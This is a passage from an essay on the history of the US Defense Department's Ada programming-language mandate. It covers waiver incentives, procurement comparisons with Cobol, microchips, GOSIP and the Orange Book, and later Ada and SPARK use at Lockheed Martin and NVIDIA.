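| Use Ada | $500,000 | $500,000 |
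| Ask for a waiver | $200,000 + 20% × $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Use C without asking | 2% × $2,000,000 | $40,000 |

The 80 percent is close to the early approval rate. The three services approved 32 of the 40 requests they had decided by mid-1988, assuming the Army refused the six it did not approve. No source gives the chance of getting caught, but the department's record-keeping suggests it was small.

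With these figures, requesting a waiver would be cheaper than not requesting one only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 15 percent. Even if the services granted every request, the manager's choice would not change, because requesting a waiver would still cost $200,000. This helps explain why so few projects applied even though the services usually approved requests.

The National Research Council found that many managers also feared a waiver request would reflect badly on them. If a manager valued avoiding this embarrassment at $250,000, the expected cost of asking would rise to $550,000, more than the cost of using Ada. A manager who was unwilling to break the rule would then choose Ada, even if C was better for the project and the service would have granted the waiver. The council reported that some managers had done this, using Ada where it was not cost-effective because they were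 afraid to ask.

The mandate therefore influenced some projects without much enforcement, but mainly those with cautious managers. These managers used Ada even where it was a poor fit, while bolder ones could avoid it in weapons where its checks would have been valuable. The example also leaves out the cost of maintenance, which usually came out of someone else's budget.

### Whether stricter enforcement would have worked

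The department could have changed these incentives by checking more projects and punishing violations, but a credible threat of punishment would have produced many more waiver requests. The responsible officials received few requests because most projects bypassed the waiver system. The National Research Council concluded that they could handle this small number, but did not have the capacity or expertise to evaluate the technical merits and long-term consequences of all the requests that full compliance would have produced.

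The council thought similar procedures could work reasonably well in organisations that understand software well, where developers ask for waivers when they make sense and managers know enough to settle disagreements. In the department, officials without this knowledge would have had to either approve requests almost automatically or refuse many good ones.

The Air Force tried to give its officials better grounds for deciding when to waive the Ada requirement by publishing a business case analysis, *Ada and C++* (Mosemann, 1991). But a general study could not settle what a particular project would cost, and the evidence on costs was open to argument. Aharonian suggested in 1994 that contractors could cite the literature of Rational, the leading Ada vendor, which also sold C++ tools and claimed that programmers could be equally cost-effective in either language. The department would then have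 had to dispute its own main supplier's claims. Aharonian was a hostile critic and cited no waiver won this way, but his point about the weak standard of proof is reasonable.

Strict enforcement would also have made the mandate's existing faults worse. The council found that the policy already encouraged managers to either write every subsystem in Ada or seek a waiver for all of them, and inspections would have added to that pressure. The Navy's custom-built computers had no Ada tools in 1985, so inspections alone could not have made projects use Ada on them.

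Lack of enforcement explains why so much C got through, but it doesn't fully explain why the mandate failed. A shortage of expertise would have made strict enforcement clumsy, and an early shortage of compilers made it impossible for some systems. The department could have enforced a narrower rule more easily, because it would have had fewer projects to check and fewer good reasons for exceptions.

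### The proposed review of software plans

The National Research Council's committee wanted to replace the waiver procedure with a Software Engineering Plan Review. A program manager would write a simple document setting out what the system had to do, how its parts fitted together and which language each part would use. The plan would also cover the budget and schedule, with reasons for believing the team could meet them. The review would therefore cover the design and process decisions that many experts considered more important than the choice of language.

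A board would then examine the plan. Its members had to include managers of similar projects, the people who would maintain the system and, where appropriate, users. This would give maintainers a say in decisions that affected their later costs, and the managers could supply some of the expertise that senior officials lacked.

For major systems, the committee tied approval of the software plan to two of the department's existing milestone reviews, which a programme had to pass before moving to its next stage of development. No system could enter these reviews until the responsible official had approved its plan. Waiver requests had previously gone through a separate process, so a project could pass its milestones without anyone settling which language it would use.

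The committee also wanted to move much of the work closer to the projects. The official in charge of a group of related systems would normally manage the reviews. Final approval for major systems would stay with the service's acquisition executive or the assistant secretary, but a service could delegate approval of smaller ones. A major command could approve a whole family of very small systems under a single plan.

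The committee considered two alternatives. One was to use the Capability Maturity Model, but that scale rates an organisation's general process and pays less attention to a particular project's technical decisions. The other was to add software questions to the milestone reviews. The committee thought this would work for information systems, but found that the board reviewing weapons often overlooked software decisions. It called such reviews highly effective and noted that AT&T, Citibank and NASA used similar ones, but it gave no figures on their results.

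In the example above, the new process would have changed the manager's best choice. Every major project would have to submit a plan, so a manager who stayed silent would miss the milestone rather than run a 2 percent risk. Asking would also be cheaper, because the manager would have to write the plan anyway. If explaining the choice of C added $50,000 of work, the expected cost of asking would fall from $300,000 to $150,000. Asking would probably be less embarrassing too, since every project would have to explain its choices.

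The proposal had weak points. A manager could promise Ada in the plan and change languages after the second milestone, unless someone checked the code. The boards would have needed experts for every major system, and experts were scarce. Managers who expected their own plans to be reviewed might also have been lenient with their colleagues. For smaller systems outside warfighting, the formal review was only a recommended practice, so managers would have kept much of their old freedom to say nothing.

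The review would probably have brought far more language decisions into the open, at least on large weapons, even if the boards had judged some of them badly. The Department of Defense never found out, because its memorandum ending the mandate made such reviews optional.

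## Whether Pentagon purchases were large enough to move the software market

By the mid-1990s the Defense Department was too small a customer to make commercial software companies adopt Ada, and stricter enforcement of the mandate would probably not have changed that. The department still bought enough to keep a specialised Ada industry in business.

According to the National Research Council, the Defense Department was a dominant customer for software in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Ada had some chance of becoming a leading commercial language. By 1996 the department was only a large customer, and the council saw virtually no such chance outside a few niches. The department's share of total demand had shrunk because commercial demand had grown so quickly, not because the department needed less software.

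### Ada's position in the mid-1990s

Capers Jones, the consultant who compared languages by function point, estimated in 1996 that Ada 83 programs made up 2 percent of US applications by number and slightly more than 3 percent by function points. He also estimated that 90,000 of the country's 1.92 million professional programmers, or just under 5 percent, worked in Ada.

The National Research Council, which reported these estimates, also informally checked job advertisements in one issue each of the Los Angeles Times and the Washington Post. Ada accounted for less than 3 percent of the more than 1,000 mentions of languages and programming tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23 percent. Both newspapers served areas with many defence contractors, so Ada's national share may have been lower.

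The market for Ada compilers and tools, worth about $200 million a year, depended mainly on defence customers. Ada also had users in commercial aviation, process control and medical instruments, where software has to meet similar demands.

Few students learned Ada. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 colleges and universities worldwide found 285 that offered any course in it. Only 6 of the 53 top-ranked graduate programmes in computer science in the United States did. The number of institutions teaching Ada had grown by 47 percent in less than three years, but the council doubted that the growth would last without strong support from the department.

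A rough calculation suggests that complete compliance with the mandate would have raised Ada's share of US software from about 3 percent to about 12 percent at most. Ada made up about 26 percent of the Pentagon's mission-critical code in 1994. If it had the same share of the Pentagon's other software, and if nearly all Ada software belonged to the Pentagon, then the Pentagon accounted for about 12 percent of US software (3 percent divided by 0.26).

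The true figure could be quite different. The calculation mixes lines of code with function points. Civilian users owned some of the Ada software, which would make the defence share smaller, but Ada was less common in the department's payroll and logistics systems, which would make it larger. Still, full compliance could have made Ada the country's main language only if defence software was several times larger than this estimate.

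### Why the early problems were hard to undo

Ada's early compilers were late, slow and expensive, which put off many of the people whose support the language needed. A compiler costs about the same to write however many people buy it. For example, if a compiler costs $5 million to develop, covering that cost takes $5,000 from each of 1,000 buyers but only $50 from each of 100,000. The small number of early Ada buyers therefore kept compiler prices high, which discouraged new buyers.

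High prices and poor compilers also made Ada harder to teach. The National Research Council noted that managers are more willing to try a language they encountered as students, and even more confident if many recent graduates know it. Colleges feel pressure to teach the languages employers ask for. Some programmers avoided Ada because they expected it to limit their careers, especially as defence companies were laying people off.

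Commercial components were also often harder to use from Ada than from C. Companies that sold database, graphics or networking software typically provided a C application programming interface, a set of procedures that let a programmer use the product from another program. An Ada version often came months or years later and often cost more. A contractor could write its own, but this could take close knowledge of both the product and the Ada compiler, and someone had to update the interface whenever the product changed.

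These interfaces became more important as project teams bought more components instead of writing everything themselves. The same kind of Ada project might have needed few of them in 1985 but many by 1995, so the cost of using Ada could rise even though the language had improved.

The Defense Department made wider adoption of Ada harder in some ways. At times it restricted exports of Ada technology, and it designed the tools it funded for its own organisations and contractors. People elsewhere had trouble getting compilers and training. A 1994 survey of people who chose programming languages in four civilian industries found that nearly all had heard of C, Cobol and Fortran. Only two-thirds had heard of Ada, and one-fifth knew its features.

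By 1996 the original technical problem had mostly gone. Ada compilers were about as good as those for similar languages, and one of them, GNAT, was free. But many organisations had evaluated and rejected Ada in the mid-1980s, had invested in other languages, and saw little reason to look at Ada again.

The council's account explains why Ada's early problems lasted, but not how much each problem mattered. Commercial companies may also have had less use for Ada's checks than the military did. In that case, better compilers in 1983 would have helped Ada but not made it a leading language.

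### A simple model of the supplier's choice

As an illustration, suppose a company sells G dollars' worth of software a year to the government and C dollars' worth to other customers. It earns a margin of m on each dollar of government sales. The government then demands a safer design, which adds p dollars of cost per dollar of sales. Other customers won't pay extra for it.

The company can respond in three ways:

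- **Sell one safe product to everyone.** This costs p(G + C).
- **Make a separate version for the government.** This costs F + pG, where F is the yearly cost of keeping up a second version.
- **Stop selling to the government.** This loses the company mG.

Suppose that total sales are $100 million, the margin is 20 percent, the premium is 5 percent and a second version costs $3 million a year. The table gives the cost of each choice in millions of dollars:

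| Government's share of sales | One safe product | Separate version | Leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 80% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 16.0 | One safe product |
| 30% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | Separate version |
| 10% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | Leaving |

With these figures, the company makes its whole product safer if the government accounts for more than 40 percent of its sales. Between 20 and 40 percent, it makes a separate, safer version for the government, and below 20 percent it stops selling to the government.

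Selling one safe product is better than leaving only if p(G + C) is less than mG. Rearranging this gives:

G ÷ (G + C) > p ÷ m

The left side is the buyer share. A customer with 12 percent of sales, the rough estimate for defence above, could get a supplier to change its whole product only if the premium was less than 12 percent of the margin. If the margin was 20 cents per dollar of sales, the safer design would have to add less than 2.4 cents per dollar to costs. That condition would have been hard to meet with Ada in the 1980s, when adopting the language meant buying expensive tools and retraining staff.

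The table keeps total sales constant, but the department's share fell mainly because commercial sales grew. If the company with $30 million in government sales sees its other sales grow from $70 million to $270 million, the government's share falls from 30 to 10 percent. Making one safe product now costs $15 million, but a separate version still costs $4.5 million and leaving the government market still costs $6 million. The separate version remains the cheapest option, so the company keeps making it however large the commercial market becomes.

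The Defense Department's spending supported a group of specialist Ada suppliers while the rest of the industry used other languages. A growing commercial market could still draw suppliers away, because a company might earn more by moving the programmers who maintained the government version of its software to commercial work. Several Ada vendors had merged by 1996, leaving two dominant ones, Rational and Aonix.

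Another assumption in the model is that a company loses its government sales if it doesn't comply. Under the Ada mandate, companies usually kept those sales because commercial products were exempt and enforcement was weak. For the company in the top row of the table, if the chance of losing the sales is only 10 percent, the expected cost of ignoring the rule falls from $16 million to $1.6 million. The company would then ignore the rule, even though the government buys 80 percent of its output.

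Better enforcement would therefore have mattered most for companies that already depended on the department. A contractor that makes only missile software has no commercial customers to consider, so the department could have insisted on Ada regardless of the wider market. The growth of commercial software does not explain why so much weapons code was written in C.

But the commercial market affected these contractors too, because they hired from the same pool of graduates and used the same kinds of computers and components as everyone else. Ada's cost premium rose as C's tools became cheaper and more programmers learned C. The council heard testimony that knowledge of weapons was scarcer and more valuable than knowledge of a language, which would have limited this effect. A company could teach Ada to experienced missile engineers more easily than it could teach missile engineering to a C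 programmer.

### Cobol

The Defense Department had succeeded once before in spreading a programming language. In 1959 it agreed to sponsor the design of a common language for business programs, which became Cobol. The department had 225 computers and 175 more on order, and moving a program from one make of computer to another was expensive. Six computer manufacturers and three government agencies took part in the design.

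By 1960 the Defense Department refused to lease or buy any computer without a Cobol compiler, according to the McGovern Foundation's *June 21, 1967*, a short retrospective on business languages. The date is probably approximate, because the first Cobol program ran only in August of that year. By September, all the manufacturers involved had announced compilers. IBM stopped developing its own business language in 1962 and made Cobol its main one. By 1970 Cobol was the most widely used programming language in the world.

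In terms of the model, a Cobol compiler was a fixed cost for the manufacturer. It added nothing to the cost of each machine, and customers who preferred another language could keep using theirs. Many private companies also wanted Cobol because they had the same trouble moving programs between computers, so a manufacturer could expect its compiler to attract them as well as the department.

Slow compilers and a lack of academic interest can hurt a language, and people later blamed them for Ada's failure, but they did not stop Cobol. A Navy evaluation in 1962 found Cobol compilers that translated between 3 and 11 statements a minute, and the National Research Council pointed out that the language was never popular in universities.

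Unlike Ada, Cobol had little established competition. Fortran, the main language at the time, was poorly suited to business programs. Ada had to compete with C, which already had cheaper compilers and soon had many more users. The Cobol rule also put pressure on manufacturers, while the Ada mandate put it mostly on the people writing each system.

The McGovern Foundation considers the purchasing rule the most important of the Pentagon policies that kept Cobol dominant. This may be true, but computer manufacturers had helped design the language, and some would have supported it without the rule. No good estimate exists of the Pentagon's share of computer sales at the time, so the Cobol case can't be used to work out how large a buyer has to be to move the market.

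### Integrated circuits

The best data on buyer share come from the early market for integrated circuits, or microchips, which combine many electronic components in one piece of semiconductor. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reproduces figures from the economist Richard Nelson. The last column below is the difference between his totals and the federal purchases:

| Year | Federal share | Sales to the federal government ($ millions) | Other sales ($ millions) |
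|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

According to an analysis quoted in FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018), microchips moved into large-scale production because NASA chose them in 1962 for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. Both agencies took a considerable risk on a new technology.

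Accounts differ on whether Apollo or Minuteman mattered more. FedTech also repeated a claim that NASA was buying 60 percent of US chip production by the mid-1960s. But according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, Apollo's guidance computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. Total chip sales from 1962 to 1965 were $140 million. The 60 percent figure may cover a shorter period, count chips rather than their value, or include other NASA projects. The museum also says Minuteman had become the largest single customer by 1965. Nelson's figures for the whole federal government are a safer guide.

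Integrated circuit prices fell quickly as production grew. Electronics World's *Integrated circuit industry* (1965) reported that many components had once cost more than $100, which discouraged industrial customers. By 1965, it reported, some simple circuits for industry cost a dollar. Its sales figures of $18 million for 1963 and $40 million for 1964 are close to Nelson's.

Government purchases of integrated circuits also encouraged private research. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development. He added that military agencies had given suppliers a reason to finish developing the chips and build factories. Noyce ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, one of the two largest suppliers, so he knew the industry well but also had an interest in military orders.

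The federal share of chip purchases fell from 100 to 37 percent in six years. This was a sign of success, because the government was buying more chips every year and private customers were buying the same technology in even larger amounts. When the Defense Department's share of the software market fell, private customers were mostly buying software written in languages other than Ada.

Integrated circuits differ from Ada in two ways. The chips soon became cheap as well as small, so nobody had to make private customers accept a permanent cost premium. The government also designed them into its own machines and paid high prices until production costs fell, rather than ordering the industry to use them. These early purchases probably sped up the fall in costs, but improvements in manufacturing methods also contributed.

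### GOSIP

In the late 1980s the government tried to standardize the protocols, or rules, that computers on a network use to exchange data. Many federal agencies already used TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet runs. An international standards body was developing a more comprehensive set, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and many officials expected it to replace TCP/IP.

Nineteen federal organisations helped write the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a purchasing standard based on OSI, according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*. *GOSIP Overview* explains that from August 1990 agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought new networking products and services or made major upgrades. The Defense Department supported the change, although its own researchers had paid for the development of TCP/IP. In 1987 Assistant Secretary Donald Latham planned to make OSI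 the only mandatory set of protocols two years after the standard was approved.

Few OSI products were available, while TCP/IP worked and had a growing number of users. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, an organisation set up to test OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its internal network in 1987. A researcher there admitted that the choice might "look bad". The organisation's computers came from Sun Microsystems, which did not yet support OSI.

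Agencies could also satisfy the rule without changing how their networks ran, by buying equipment that supported OSI and leaving that part switched off. According to a paper quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), a post to an internet history discussion group, many network administrators continued to use TCP/IP and noted that the government had told them what to buy but not what to use.

Private customers showed little interest in OSI either. Crocker (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, a reply in the same discussion, recalled managing engineers at a company that sold both OSI and TCP/IP software in the late 1980s. Europe was the centre of support for OSI but also a major source of the company's TCP/IP revenue. This is one person's memory of one company, though it fits the wider result.

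Tech Monitor reported that the Commerce Department eventually proposed letting agencies choose whatever protocols suited them, including internet standards. Nextgov's *A matter of standards* (2004) treats GOSIP as an example of commercial buyers gaining influence over standards as the government lost it.

GOSIP's failure suggests that copying the Cobol rule may not be enough. Robert Dewar suggested in 1997 that the department could help Ada by buying only computers with good Ada compilers. The GOSIP rule was similar, since suppliers had to offer OSI but nobody had to use it. It failed because the alternative already worked and more products supported it.

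A similar requirement worked better for Posix, a standard for the services that an operating system provides to programs. The National Research Council observed that hardware companies had come to accept Posix support as a condition of selling to the Defense Department, and it wanted them to treat Ada compilers the same way. According to Tech Monitor, the Commerce Department kept the Posix requirement when it proposed dropping GOSIP. Neither source reports how many private customers wanted Posix, so it isn't clear whether federal purchasing was what led companies to support it.

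### The Orange Book

In August 1983, two months after the department announced its Ada policy, a computer security centre at the National Security Agency published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for rating the security of commercial systems. In 1985 the criteria became a military standard and therefore a requirement for defence systems, according to the National Academies.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives a detailed history by one of the reviewers who influenced the criteria. The ratings rose from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system let users decide who could read their files, and it kept records of security events. From B1 upwards, the system had to keep classified information from users without the right clearance, even if a file's owner wanted to share it. A1 also required mathematical methods to check the design.

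The centre expected companies to start with C2 and move up as demand grew, but few did. By 1990 companies had completed only 20 evaluations, 12 of them at C2, and two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled the evaluation of its high-security system that year because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

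The government had more success with a modest demand. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use systems that met the C2 security level. Most suppliers had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level, and it became hard for an agency to buy an unevaluated commercial operating system. Companies completed 56 evaluations at all levels from 1991 to 1998, including evaluations of new versions of the same products.

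The government wanted both C2 and the higher ratings, so its share of sales can't explain why companies met the demand for C2 but not for the others. Companies could add C2 features at little cost to the product that everyone bought, while a B2 system needed much more work and commercial customers didn't want it. The supplier model predicts this result when the government's share stays constant and the premium rises.

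Even small premiums for security could matter. IBM's security product RACF received only a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that adding this control would slow the system too much. A competing product included it and received the higher C2 rating at about the same time.

The higher ratings had other problems besides cost. In a Navy experiment with secure email, a system built on the strict rules for classified information was almost unusable. Companies also complained that evaluators kept changing their interpretation of the criteria and demanded extra documents. Suppliers could not be sure in advance what a rating would cost, which made the investment riskier.

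Lipner concluded that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how companies built their products. He left open whether they would have added the C2 features anyway. In the late 1990s, people looking for security flaws found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. The government may therefore have gained little security even when products met its requirements.

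### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Government's share of sales | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobol | Unknown | Bought only computers with a Cobol compiler | Cobol became the most widely used language |
| Integrated circuits | 100% in 1962, 37% in 1968 | Bought large numbers for spacecraft and missiles | Prices fell and private sales overtook federal ones |
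| GOSIP | Unknown | Required new network purchases to support OSI | Agencies and companies kept using TCP/IP |
| Orange Book, C2 | Unknown | Required C2 for national security systems | Most major suppliers complied |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | Unknown | Published criteria and expected demand to grow | Few products, and most major suppliers gave up |

A large government share of purchases is one possible explanation for success, but only the integrated circuit case has figures for it. Comparing the other cases would require unusually good data, because the relevant share is the government's share of purchases of a particular product at a particular time. For example, the government could buy a small share of all operating systems and still be almost the only buyer of systems for classified information.

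Demand from other customers fits the results better. Private companies wanted a common business language, and chips once the price fell, but they had little use for OSI or for strict controls on classified data. When other customers want the same design, the supplier can recover its costs from them, and the government only has to get production started.

Timing fits these cases almost as well. The government acted on Cobol and integrated circuits while the markets were young and customers had few established alternatives. By 1990, TCP/IP already had many users. Ada is harder to classify because the department began early enough to have some influence, but good compilers arrived only after many organisations had committed to other languages.

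Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. In both of the clear successes, the government acted early and other customers came to want the same thing, so either could be the cause. The cases are also well known partly because their results were dramatic, and a fuller list might contain more quiet successes like Posix. Comparing C2 with B2 within the Orange Book is more informative than comparing separate cases, because the buyer was the same. But the government required C2 more firmly than B2, and equally firm requirements might have produced more B2 systems.

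The two clear successes also didn't involve the hardest problem in the supplier model, a lasting cost that other customers refuse to pay. Cobol added little to the cost of a computer, and integrated circuits soon saved money. The closest match to that problem is the C2 security rating, which the government used to get companies to add modest safeguards to the products they sold to everyone.

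## Where Ada was used after the requirement ended

Ada was still used after the mandate ended, mainly in systems where failures are very expensive. However, it was not chosen as the main language for the F-35 fighter, one of the programmes its supporters most wanted.

Predictions about Ada's future varied widely in 1996 and 1997. The National Research Council expected Ada's tools and workforce to weaken without central funding, and Ralph Crafts warned of renewed "software anarchy". The Aerospace Industries Association expected Ada to keep its place in large embedded systems on merit. Twenty years after repeal, Hamilton and Pape still considered the council's case for continued support "compelling", though Hamilton was hardly neutral because he ran the Ada Joint Program Office when the mandate ended.

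At that time Ada was the most common language in the Defense Department's mission-critical software. It was also second to Cobol in payroll, logistics and similar systems, which had more than 8 million lines of Ada, according to the National Research Council. That code would have sustained some demand for Ada compilers whatever languages new projects used, so the languages chosen for new projects are better evidence of what people thought of Ada.

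### The first decade without the rule

Three years after the mandate was repealed, several Ada vendors told Keller (2000, *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world*) that its end had done no harm and might have helped, because customers now judged the language on its technical and financial merits. Green Hills Software said its Ada business was growing by 40 to 50 percent a year. Another vendor, DDC-I, reported new uses in yachts and video equipment.

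But Green Hills also told Keller that overall demand for Ada was not growing quickly and that much of its new business came from competitors who were leaving the market. A company can grow fast this way even in a shrinking market. For example, if its share rises from 10 percent of a $200 million market to 18 percent of a $160 million market, its annual sales rise 44 percent, from $20 million to $28.8 million. Many of the projects Green Hills listed were upgrades of existing aircraft, such as the B-52 bomber and the C-17 transport, so they may be weak evidence of new demand.

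Some vendors had hoped that repeal would end engineers' hostility towards Ada, but the language's bad reputation did not disappear entirely. Wolfe wrote in *There's Still Some Life Left in Ada* that people regarded it as a remnant of bloated military engineering, although he thought it made software more reliable in return for more design work.

By 2008, most military developers had stayed with C or moved to C++, and some later took up Java, according to Route Fifty's *The return of Ada* (2008). Ada remained the preferred language in parts of the aviation industry. Robert Dewar, by then president of AdaCore, said that in the Defense Department "nothing ever disappears". The shift to other languages looks more like the association's forecast than Crafts's, since developers settled on a few popular commercial languages instead of inventing hundreds of their own.

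Earlier public spending also helped Ada survive. Route Fifty reported in 1998 that the Ada Joint Program Office had supported the development of GNAT, the free Ada compiler, before the office closed.

### Why the F-35 used C++

In 1996 the Aerospace Industries Association called Ada a strong contender for the Joint Strike Fighter, which became the F-35. After Lockheed Martin won the contract in 2001, Richard Riehle asked in an internet discussion group whether the original plan to use Ada still held. Another participant doubted the plan had got very far. He said Lockheed Martin would reuse most of its work on the X-35 prototype and produce C++ code in three phases.

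Card (2001), in *JSF Avionics Software will be C++*, believed Ada would appear only in older components and in parts from subcontractors, such as the engine controls. Lockheed Martin itself may have continued some Ada work, because a Green Hills press release that Craeynest reposted said it would use the AdaMULTI development tools.

These posts are informal, but Lockheed Martin's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005) confirms their main point. It states that "portions" of the aircraft's onboard code would be in C++.

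The reasons for choosing C++ are less clear. In the introduction to the standard, Lockheed Martin listed advantages of C++ without comparing it with Ada. It noted that C++ supports hiding a module's internal details, building new kinds of data from existing ones, and writing code that works with several types, and that it remains compatible with traditional C programming. Ada 95 also supported the first three, so compatibility with C is the only listed advantage that Ada lacked. That compatibility would have made it easier to use existing C code and employ C programmers.

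Hiring may also have mattered. *Air Vehicle c coding standards compete with Ada* (2010), a blogger's notes on an article about defence software, mentions that college graduates saw Ada as unmarketable experience. Marin David Condic, speculating about companies in general, suggested in 2001 that programmers preferred C++ for their careers and that managers found C++ staff easier to hire. Both explanations fit what the National Research Council had found about students and job advertisements, but neither comes from the people who made the decision.

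Lockheed Martin restricted its programmers to a subset of C++ that it intended to be "safer", adding its own restrictions to the car industry's rules for writing C in vehicles. For example, no function could exceed 200 lines, and no program could modify its own code. The company warned that following the rules would not guarantee an error-free product.

The standard had its own version of a waiver. To break an advisory rule, a programmer needed approval from the software engineering lead. Breaking a mandatory rule also required approval from the software product manager. If the rule required verification, the programmer had to record the exception in the file that contained it. This procedure was much shorter than the Air Force's old waiver process, and later reviewers could find the recorded exceptions without searching through correspondence.

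Checking code against the rules still took extra tools and work. Perforce's *Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) C++ Coding Standards 2005*, a data sheet for a commercial code checker, counts 233 rules, 29 of which cannot be enforced by analysing the source code alone. The 2024 version of the checker enforces 139 of the other 204, or 68 percent, which leaves the rest to other tools or human reviewers. According to the blogger's notes, the earlier F-22 fighter also combined analysis tools with a restricted language, in its case a subset of Ada 83.

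The switch from Ada on the F-22 to C++ on the F-35 suggests that the mandate influenced the choice of language. Lockheed Martin led both programmes, and it chose C++ for much of the new work soon after the requirement ended. But C++ had also become much more popular between the two designs. If the mandate had remained, Lockheed Martin might have obtained a waiver or, like many earlier contractors, used C++ without one. It is impossible to say how many projects chose a different language because the mandate ended.

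For the same reason, the F-35's later software problems are not evidence that C++ was a mistake. Nobody wrote the same software in Ada for comparison, and problems on such a large project can come from changing requirements or difficult testing as well as from the language.

### SPARK and NVIDIA's firmware

The best-documented new user is the chipmaker NVIDIA. It adopted SPARK, a subset of Ada designed to let programmers prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. Programmers write "contracts" that state what each part of a program requires and what it must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies them.

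In the earlier example with ten sensor readings, Ada caught the bad slot number when the program ran. In SPARK, the programmer could write:

```ada
Readings : array (0 .. 9) of Integer;

procedure Store (Slot : Integer; Value : Integer)
  with Pre => Slot in 0 .. 9;      -- the contract

Store (Next_Slot, 250);            -- not proved: Next_Slot may be 10
```

The tool first assumes that the contract holds and proves that `Store` never writes outside the array. Then, for each call to `Store`, it tries to prove that the slot number is between 0 and 9. It can't prove that here, so it reports the call before anyone runs the program. The programmer might add a test for bad slot numbers or correct `Next_Slot`. Once the tool has proved every such condition, the program no longer needs the run-time check, which saves memory and processor time.

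The proof shows only that the program meets its contract, the formal specification of what the code should do. If the contract specifies ten sensors but the aircraft has twelve, the tool can prove that the program handles those ten correctly, but the proof doesn't cover the other two.

*Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which sold NVIDIA the tools, gives NVIDIA's reasons for adopting SPARK. Attackers were increasingly targeting firmware, the low-level software built into chips and devices, which is expensive to update after sale. NVIDIA had mostly written its firmware in C and C++. Daniel Rohrer, its vice president of software security, said that testing never showed when a program was secure enough, so the company looked for something more measurable. His team responded by asking what would happen if NVIDIA just stopped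 using C.

In late 2018 a small team tried SPARK on two existing programs. One was a root of trust, the code that other security processors rely on, and the other managed protected regions of memory. Within three months, it had converted nearly all of both programs from C to SPARK. An engineer later compared SPARK modules with equivalent C modules and found almost identical machine instructions and no difference in speed.

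NVIDIA's engineers were sceptical at first, and one called his early attempts to prove complicated algorithms "disastrous". James Xu, a manager, had expected development to take twice as long as in C. He said the effect on schedules was "a minor annoyance" if teams used SPARK for small, well-isolated and valuable parts of the software. SPARK code can be linked with C code, so NVIDIA did not have to rewrite the rest.

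The number of NVIDIA developers trained in SPARK rose from five at the end of 2018 to more than fifty in the second quarter of 2022, which was still only about 0.2 percent of the company's more than 25,000 employees. NVIDIA was choosing a safer language only for the parts of its software where failure would be most serious, much as the National Research Council had proposed for large military systems.

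No government required NVIDIA to use SPARK, but its customers examined its security closely, and a proof was easier to defend to them than a list of tests. Help Net Security's *AdaCore enhances security-critical firmware with NVIDIA* reported that NVIDIA also wanted a more efficient way to show that its products met ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics in cars. NVIDIA needed evidence of safety to satisfy these customers and standards, but it could choose which language to use to provide it.

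*Maximum Security Vision*, Sundaram's post on NVIDIA's own blog, confirms that the company was using Ada and SPARK in certain firmware elements to reduce the risk of human error. The benefits are harder to judge, because AdaCore published the case study to attract customers and the NVIDIA employees it quoted gave no count of defects before and after the change. Their account is good evidence of why a company might choose SPARK, but much weaker evidence of how many faults it avoided.

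### Other users in 2025 and 2026

Outside chip firmware, most of the recent information also comes from AdaCore. In the same case study, the company described Latitude, a French start-up that chose Ada and SPARK for the flight software of Zephyr, its small satellite launcher. Latitude compared several languages and expected Ada and SPARK to reduce life-cycle costs and help with later certification. Like NVIDIA, it had no old Ada code to preserve, so its choice is better evidence of the language's current appeal than another upgrade of the B-52 would be.

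AdaCore's *Ada and Rust are highlighted by the NSA and CISA* (2025) also mentions Ada's use in components of the International Space Station. It gives rail as an example of an industry whose long-lived systems need lasting support, but names no railway that used Ada. The language has continued to develop, and its current standard is Ada 2022.

In July 2026 AdaCore claimed that significantly more US aerospace and defence projects were choosing Ada, SPARK or Rust, a newer language that also prevents many memory errors. The projects included flight controls, uncrewed vehicles and satellites, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *AdaCore reports increased adoption of memory safe programming languages* (2026). AdaCore did not name the projects or say how many there were. Because it reported the three languages together, the increase could be mostly in Rust.

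AdaCore supported its claim with a survey by the research firm VDC of more than 500 people who make decisions about embedded software. The survey found that Ada projects were four times as likely as C projects to finish ahead of schedule, though this ratio alone doesn't show how common early finishes were. It also found that median development costs were two to four times as high with C and C++ as with memory-safe languages. These differences are larger than most of those in the 1990s studies, but the same doubt about which companies choose Ada applies.

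### What the US government now recommends

The US government is again advising companies on programming languages, this time mainly to prevent cyberattacks. It promotes memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or writing parts of memory that it shouldn't. This prevents errors such as the out-of-range write in the earlier C example, or the use of memory after the program has released it. Such errors account for about 70 percent of critical security vulnerabilities, according to Microsoft and Google research cited by Unmanned Systems Technology.

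Ada meets this description, but official lists of memory-safe languages do not always include it. The National Security Agency (NSA) information sheet *Software Memory Safety* names Ada along with Java, Rust, Python and others. In December 2023, the NSA and its partner agencies listed C#, Go, Java, Python, Rust and Swift, but not Ada.

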